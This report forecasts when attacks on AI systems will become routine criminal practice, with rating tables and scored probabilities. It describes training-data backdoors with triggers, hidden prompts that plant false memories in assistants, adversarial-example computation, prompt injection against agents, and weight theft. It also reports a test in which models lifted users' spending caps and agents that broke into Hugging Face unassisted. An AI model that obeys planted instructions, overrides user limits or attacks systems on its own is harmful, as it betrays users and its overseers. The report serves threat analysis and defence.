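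Someone who steals a model's weights needs expensive chips and skilled staff to run the model. A state has both, but a criminal gang would have to find a buyer who does. That buyer can already download a free model only some months behind the stolen one. The gang's best option is probably to threaten to publish the weights unless the company pays, as ransomware gangs do with stolen files.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack weights and sets out five levels of security. The third should stop criminal gangs and many insiders. The fifth should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND thought no company could yet do that without help from national security agencies. When Anthropic tightened its security in 2025, it said the new measures were not meant to stop the most sophisticated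 state attackers.

The known cases are mostly leaks by hobbyists and insiders:

- In October 2022 someone broke into NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing and image tools, and its image model spread online.
- In March 2023 Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers.
- In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models.

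State interest in AI secrets is better documented than state theft of weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers. There is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a leading model's weights but, as with other spying, that doesn't show it hasn't happened.

### Poisoning the training data

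An attacker who poisons training data often wants the model to behave normally until a trigger, such as an odd word, appears in its input. People used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

In October 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The smallest normally trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each made of the opening of a real document, a trigger word and random text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all, to check that the results weren't luck.

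A hundred poisoned documents in the training data did not work reliably, but 250 made models of every size tested write gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens. If the attack had needed the same share of the training data in every model, attacking the largest would have taken about 5,400 documents.

The attack is therefore cheap, but the result is weaker evidence that anyone would want to use it. Gibberish is one of the easiest effects to plant, and the researchers did not show that 250 documents would make a much larger commercial model leak secrets or write unsafe code. The attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters, wait months for the model's release, and find a way to get the trigger into its input. A criminal who wants money has little reason to do all this when a poisoned software package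 brings in money within days.

Real attempts to corrupt what models learn have mostly come from pranksters, protesters and spammers. In March 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. Google reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts in a few months to retrain Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as wanted. Artists have used Nightshade, a tool released in January 2024, to alter their pictures so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong things. In January 2026, the organisers of Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed faulty text to AI companies' crawlers. None of these cases shows that a criminal planted a working trigger in a leading language model.

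### Search results and memory

News stories often use "poisoning" for two other attacks that don't change the training data. An attacker can publish pages that an assistant finds when it searches the web, or get an assistant to save a false note in its memory of a user. Both attacks take effect immediately and end when someone removes the page or note. In 2024 the researcher Johann Rehberger used a web page to plant false memories in ChatGPT.

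Businesses already have a reason to manipulate AI assistants, because being recommended by one brings in customers. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that it had found over 50 different prompts from 31 companies hidden behind buttons such as "Summarize with AI". The prompts told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The number of assistants that followed the instructions is unknown.

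States also have a motive. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Russian network of websites called Pravda in about a third of its tests. Other researchers later asked a broader set of questions, and chatbots repeated such claims only about 5 percent of the time, mostly on subjects that reliable sources had written little about. The rates differ mostly because the researchers asked different questions, so neither is the rate an ordinary user would see.

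A forecaster should treat these attacks separately from poisoned training data. They resemble the old business of manipulating search rankings, and will probably become routine much sooner than data poisoning.

### Adversarial examples

In 2013 researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make an image classifier misread it. The usual way to find such changes is to compute the gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The attacker then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error:

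altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient)

Here ε is the size of the step. In the best-known example, published by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, a step of 0.007 made a model classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up. If a picture consists of 150,000 numbers and each has a weight of 0.01 in the model's score, moving each by 0.007 in the worst direction shifts the score by 10.5.

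Thousands of papers followed, but very few attacks were recorded. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues explained why in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022). They examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector and found that the makers used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. Computing a gradient requires access to the model or a very large number of test queries, and an attacker who only needs to get past the filter can stop at the first trick that works.

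Cases reported before and since fit that explanation. In 2021 Chinese prosecutors described two people who had fooled a tax office's face recognition with videos made from bought photographs, and had issued fake invoices worth about 500 million yuan. In December 2024 the security firm Group-IB described more than 1,100 attempts to get past an Indonesian lender's identity checks with AI-altered images. Scammers also use hidden text, which requires no gradients, to evade email scanners and advertisement reviewers.

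In all of these cases, a model blocked criminals from making money in ways they already knew. Evading spam filters, fraud checks, malware scanners and identity checks is profitable, and evasion of spam filters has been routine for twenty years. As far as public evidence shows, computed adversarial examples are still at the "demonstrated" stage. They would become more useful to attackers if filters could stop the simple tricks.

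### Ratings and the limits of research attention

The table rates each class of attack as of December 2026, from the point of view of whoever gains most from it. It rates search and memory poisoning separately.

| | Distillation | Weight theft | Poisoned training data | Poisoned search and memory | Computed adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Rival companies | States | Saboteurs, protesters | Advertisers, propagandists | People blocked by a filter |
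| Latest stage | Traded, by September 2026 | Seen in use, October 2022 | Seen in use, March 2016, on a chatbot | Seen in use, by March 2025 | Demonstrated, 2013 |
| Payoff | Good | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Cash-out route | None needed | None needed by a state, poor for a gang | Poor | Good, through sales | Good, through existing frauds |
| Density of viable targets | Good, since one model is enough | Fair, since few companies hold such weights | Poor | Good | Fair |
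| Cost to build | Good | Poor | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Older methods | Research costs far more | Distillation gives a rough copy for less | Poisoned packages pay sooner | Search manipulation carried over | Simple tricks do the same job |

Ranking these classes by research attention would give a different order. The latest edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning has over 400 references, and researchers have written a great deal about adversarial examples and poisoning. MITRE's ATLAS, which links attack techniques to documented cases, has no entry for three of the eleven attack types that Kiribuchi and colleagues describe. One of the three is Rowhammer, which changes a model by flipping bits in a computer's memory.

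Researchers choose problems that are new, easy to measure and possible to study without a victim. Adversarial images meet all three conditions, since anyone can download a classifier and report how often changes of a given size ε fool it. Using fake accounts to copy a competitor's model is ordinary engineering combined with fraud, and offers little to publish. Researchers misjudged the cloud in the same way when they concentrated on attacks that let one customer spy on another, while criminals used stolen keys.

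There are two reasons not to dismiss the research. Publication may have prevented some attacks by prompting companies to add filters or limit what their interfaces reveal. And a planted trigger does nothing visible until somebody uses it, so a state that poisoned a model and waited could go undetected for years. For criminals, though, a paper mainly shows when an attack reached the "demonstrated" stage and roughly what it costs. Estimating when they will use the attack still requires finding out who would pay for the result.

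## Turn the ratings into forecasts that can be scored

Unlike a rating of "good" or "fair", a forecast with a date and a test can be checked later. The table lists the attack classes in the order they are likely to become routine. In the last column, "help" means that attackers could carry over an older method or market, and "compete" means that an older method gets the same result with fewer resources.

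| Order | Attack class | Latest stage | Payoff | Cash-out route | Density of viable targets | Cost to build | Older methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stolen access | Traded, by September 2024 | Good | Good | Good | Good | Help |
| 2 | Distillation | Traded, by September 2026 | Good | None needed | Good | Good | Cost far more |
| 3 | Attacks on AI software | Traded, by January 2026 | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Help |
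| 4 | Malicious packages and add-ons | Repeated for gain, by March 2026 | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Help |
| 5 | Jailbreaking | Traded, by May 2024 | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Compete |
| 6 | Poisoned search and memory | Seen in use, by March 2025 | Fair | Good | Good | Good | Help |
| 7 | Prompt injection, coding agents | Seen in use, February 2026 | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Compete |
| 8 | Prompt injection, payment agents | Seen in use, May 2026 | Good | Good in cryptocurrency, fair by card | Poor | Good | Compete |
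| 9 | Prompt injection, mail agents | Demonstrated, June 2025 | Good | Fair | Poor, but growing | Good | Compete |
| 10 | Prompt injection, browsing agents | Demonstrated, 2023 | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good | Compete |
| 11 | Weight theft | Seen in use, October 2022 | Good | None needed by a state, poor for a gang | Fair | Poor | Compete |
| 12 | Computed adversarial examples | Demonstrated, 2013 | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | Compete |
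| 13 | Poisoned training data | Seen in use, March 2016 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Compete |

### Reasons for the order

Stolen access comes first because it rates well on every factor and has an established resale trade. Distillation ranks lower because only a few companies do it and it rarely shows up in breach statistics, though its enormous volumes could arguably put it first. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony by an industry body, also describes distillation as rising.

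Attackers exploit flaws in AI software within hours, but they often gain no more than they would from any other server. Malicious packages are already routine in software generally. Security MEA's *Top 5 Most Dangerous New Attack Techniques to Watch* reports that attackers published more than 454,000 malicious packages in 2025, 75 percent more than the year before. Packages aimed at AI are a more recent development.

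Jailbreaking ranks lower than its stage suggests because attackers can increasingly use free models instead. Poisoned search and memory rank above prompt injection against agents because an advertiser only needs an assistant that makes recommendations, not one that can pay or send files.

Coding agents rank first in the prompt injection group because they have access to keys that criminals already resell. Payment and email agents should come next as more people authorize them to act. States will probably continue to commit most thefts of model weights. Computed adversarial examples rank above poisoned training data because attackers can make money by getting past a filter but usually can't by spoiling a model, although pranksters have already poisoned a chatbot.

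When these ratings were made, criminals or rival companies had already succeeded with the top four classes, so the order is a forecast only from about fifth place down.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published two forecasts. One, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), said AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. It did not cover attacks on AI systems. ISMS.online's *Where AI Threats Are Heading and What to Do About Them* says many of the NCSC's predictions came true. That is plausible, but the NCSC gave no measure of volume or impact that would settle it.

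In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the NCSC said attackers would almost certainly exploit AI systems connected to companies' data, and named prompt injection, software flaws and supply-chain attacks as ways in. Attackers have since used all three, though the NCSC didn't say which would come first.

The NCSC also judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, because skilled people would have to stay involved. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 percent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a person directing the attack. BioCatch's *OpenAI's agent attack on Hugging Face* describes a multi-stage intrusion. A strict judge could still decide that the attack doesn't count because no human attacker ordered it, and the NCSC's wording leaves this unclear.

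The pace had changed as well. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that in November 2025 it estimated the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded both trends.

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a forecast of 30 percent:

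(0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it happened, and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it didn't

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The NCSC's forecast scores well or badly depending on how one reads "fully automated".

Security firms' yearly predictions are harder to score because they rarely include probabilities. Trend Micro's *The Easy Way In/Out* predicted that deepfakes (fake images, video or voices made with AI) would be the biggest AI-related threat of 2025, but didn't say whether "biggest" meant money, victims or cases. It also predicted that attackers would hijack AI agents, but the first confirmed victims came in February 2026, about two months too late. Its summary table of risks omitted stolen access to AI models, which criminals were already reselling.

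Trend Micro's *The AI-fication of Cyberthreats* named prompt injection and flaws in the servers that run models as threats for 2026, and both led to attacks that year. It also predicted "minor incidents" involving tampered models, which was almost certain to come true. Trend Micro had not yet seen criminals register package names that AI models invent by mistake, but called it only a matter of time. That prediction can't be proven wrong because it has no deadline.

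Questions on forecasting sites are more exact. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) specified which countries counted, who had to attribute the attack, and what qualified as disruption, such as an outage of at least two hours. It excluded Poland by name, so the attack on Polish energy sites that month could not have counted even if the attackers had used AI.

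Two Metaculus questions share the title *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs*. One had a deadline of 30 September 2024, and the other, from 2023, had a deadline three months later. A third Metaculus question, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), covered any such disaster widely attributed to an AI cyberattack.

| Question | Forecasters | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
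|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack using language models before 30 September 2024 (Metaculus) | 32 | 35 percent | No | 0.12 |
| The same before 1 January 2025 (Metaculus) | 132 | 0.4 percent | No | 0.00002 |
| Billion-dollar disaster before 2025 (dschwarz and will_aldred) | 84 | 0.5 percent | No | 0.00003 |
| State attack using AI disrupts infrastructure before July 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | 67 | 4 percent | No | 0.0016 |

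These scores look better than they are. Every answer was no, so someone who always said 0 percent would have beaten all four crowds. The RAND figure is also the crowd's last forecast before the question closed, when little time remained for the event to happen. A fair comparison requires setting the forecast date in advance. Metaculus does this with a "spot scoring time", which fell two days after opening for its question with the January 2025 deadline.

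All four questions are about AI as the attacker's tool. In a Metaculus question about AI as the target, forecasters gave a 9 percent chance that an attack on AI systems would cause a significant American blackout before 2028.

### Five forecasts

The probabilities in the next table are this reference's own estimates, made on 5 December 2026. Every test needs confirmation directly from the named source. An entry in an incident database such as the OECD's isn't enough.

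| Attack class | What has to happen | Deadline | Who settles it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A company reports the number of exchanges or accounts in a campaign that ran in 2027 and used fraudulent accounts or got around a technical control | 31 December 2027 | Anthropic, Google or OpenAI | 85 percent |
| Stolen access | The same yearly report gives a number or share of cases in which intruders used a victim's AI access, in two editions running | 31 December 2028 | Verizon's or Google's yearly reports | 50 percent |
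| Prompt injection | During 2027, outsiders' text makes AI agents hand over money or goods in three separate thefts, each leaving the thief with at least $10,000 | 31 December 2027 | The victim, the agent's operator, a court or a firm that traces cryptocurrency | 35 percent |
| Weight theft | Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI is confirmed to have lost the full weights of a private model to outsiders during 2027 | 31 December 2027 | The company, or the American or British government | 10 percent |
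| Poisoned training data | Somebody makes money from a trigger planted in a language model's training data | 31 December 2028 | A court, a government or the model's maker | 5 percent |

This section has no forecast for attacks on AI software because the obvious forecast, that attackers will exploit another flaw in it next year, is too safe to be worth scoring.

If all five probabilities are right, the expected average Brier score is about 0.15. But five forecasts are too few to show skill. If a company announced a theft of model weights in 2027, that forecast would score 0.81 and add 0.16 to the average.

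### Where the probabilities come from

Each estimate starts with past cases and a simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession:

probability = (cases that made it in time + 1) / (all cases + 2)

The added numbers stop a handful of cases from producing a forecast of 0 or 100 percent.

The past lags are probably too long for AI, because people are adopting it faster than they adopted the web and attacks cost less to build. Security MEA reports that researchers found new exploitable flaws for as little as $116 in model use. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, AI lets unskilled attackers work at the level of much better ones, though the evidence comes only from misuse of Anthropic's models. These sources don't give an exact multiplier, so the calculation uses the past lags once unchanged and once halved, then takes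 the midpoint.

**Stolen access.** Five earlier kinds of attack, on phones, cryptocurrency, personal computers (ransomware), the web and the cloud, took about two, four, five, seven and eight years to go from repeated gain to routine. Thieves were selling AI access by September 2024, and the deadline falls four and a quarter years later. Two of the five attacks became routine within that time, which gives 3/7, or 43 percent. If the lags are halved, all five do, which gives 6/7, or 86 percent. The estimate is 50 percent, below the midpoint of 64 percent, because one publisher has to print a figure twice in a row and because all five past cases did eventually become routine.

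**Prompt injection.** The relevant lag is the time from demonstration to repeated gain. It was up to nine years for SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and up to 16 for ransomware and phone worms. Nobody is known to have profited from spying between cloud customers in the 17 years since it was demonstrated, or from computed adversarial examples in 13. Researchers demonstrated indirect prompt injection in February 2023, 4.8 years before the deadline. None of the six cases reached repeated gain that quickly, which gives a forecast of 1/8, or 13 percent. If the lags are halved, two do, and the forecast is 3/8, or 38 percent.

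The midpoint is 25 percent. The estimate is higher, at 35 percent, because a thief has already taken money this way, from the wallet linked to Grok. The result depends heavily on how much AI shortens the lags. If AI cut them to a quarter, four of the six cases would happen in time and the formula would give 63 percent.

**Distillation.** American agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, so campaigns occurred in three out of three calendar years. That gives 4/5, or 80 percent. Better defences may make campaigns smaller, but a small one still counts. The companies also have commercial and political reasons to publish figures, which raises the estimate slightly.

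**Weight theft.** None of the four companies has announced such a theft in the four years since ChatGPT came out. The formula gives 1/6, or 17 percent, for the next year. The estimate is lower because the company has to notice the theft and somebody has to disclose it.

Other forecasters have given higher figures. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights*, a market where people bet play money, stood at 41 percent in May 2026 for an announcement before 2027. One trader betting against it argued that an announcement would require a successful break-in, the loss of the weights rather than other data, and a public admission. If nobody announces a theft by the end of December, the 41 percent will score 0.17. Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system* had a median of 65 percent for a theft or leak before 2030, from only six forecasters. That question covers a longer period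 and includes leaks, which are easier for insiders and have already happened to other companies.

A forecast of a theft can also differ from a forecast of its announcement. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated how well AI companies will protect their weights, as part of AI 2027, a scenario in which China steals an American model early in 2027. If a theft like that stayed secret, the forecast in the table would still resolve as no.

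**Poisoned training data.** Industrial controllers are the closest comparison, because criminals have had no good way to profit from attacking them. In the 26 years since the first known attack, there has been no clear case of criminals profiting from one. Laplace's rule then gives a 2/29 chance, or about 7 percent, of a clear case in the next two years. The estimate here is lower, at 5 percent, because a planted trigger can stay hidden. Cheaper attacks don't raise it much, since poisoning a model was already cheap.

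### Signs that should move a forecast

Proofpoint found only advertisements for prompt injection tools, and advertised prices are weak evidence without buyers. Customer reviews, renewed subscriptions or several sellers undercutting one another would be much stronger. The sellers also plan to hide instructions in online advertisements, which is worth watching because one advertisement can appear on many sites and so reach more of the few agents that can act. Sophos has seen more criminals advertising for AI specialists since January 2026, but this is an ambiguous sign because most of them may want help using AI as a tool rather than attacking it.

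Suppose a forecaster thinks clear evidence of repeat buyers is three times as likely to appear if the prompt injection forecast is true as if it is false. If that evidence appears, the odds go from 35 to 65 to 105 to 65, which raises the probability from 35 to 62 percent. Writing down this multiplier before the evidence arrives makes it harder to overreact to a dramatic news story.

Insurance claims are better evidence than detections because an insurer normally asks for proof of a loss before paying. If insurers began reporting hijacked agents as a separate category of claim, all the prompt injection forecasts should rise. New AI exclusions in insurance policies are weaker evidence, because insurers can add them out of worry alone.

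Agents are also gaining the power to make payments, partly without the banks' consent. According to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, major American banks have detected agents in customers' accounts, often because customers had given an agent their password. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that, from 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's terms hold customers responsible for what their agents do, including mistakes. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) describes similar changes at other large banks. These changes could weaken the evidence on fraud as well as customers' protection, because a bank that treats a hijacked agent's payment as the customer's own may not record it as fraud.

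The most important factor is whether a spending limit is enforced outside the model. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* says Robinhood's accounts for agents keep the money separate, cap spending and include a way to shut the agent off. A thief who hijacked such an agent could take only what was in that account. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes a test by Cornell Tech and Yale researchers in which nine of ten leading models lifted spending caps that users had set. If many agents with real money could lift their caps, payment agents should rank higher.

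Finally, criminals will have more reason to target agents if deceiving people becomes less profitable, but there is no sign of that yet. American consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, up 25 percent, according to American Banker. In Axios' *AI's threat to your money* (2026), the co-founder of a fraud-prevention firm says AI is making fraud both convincing and cheap. Two years of falling losses would be a reason to raise the forecasts for mail and payment agents.

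Some events would change a forecast too much for a simple adjustment. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* handles this with a conditional forecast that worms could plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra damage a year if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the best exploits. Scorers should leave out such a forecast if its condition isn't met.

### Common errors

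People often choose only the past cases that fit. For the prompt injection estimate, a forecaster who remembered only SQL injection, cross-site scripting and ransomware, which all became profitable crimes, would have got a midpoint of 40 percent instead of 25. That forecaster would have left out phone worms, which arrived very late, and two attacks that criminals never seem to have used. Those are easy to forget because few people write about them.

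With AI, it is even easier to count demonstrations as attacks by mistake. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day in August 2025 on flaws in products such as ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Constantin reported that four teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. These were all researchers' tests, but anyone who counted them as attacks would think that attacks on agents were already common.

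Forecasters also assume that defences will stay the same, as the people who expected phone worms did. A single fixed check on payments could make forecasts about payment agents wrong in the same way.

The hardest error to notice is ignoring an older method that gets attackers the same thing. Coding agents have better ratings for payoff and cash-out than AI software does, but they rank seventh because attackers can steal the same keys with malicious packages, which rank fourth. If package registries became much better at catching malicious uploads, coding agents should move up.
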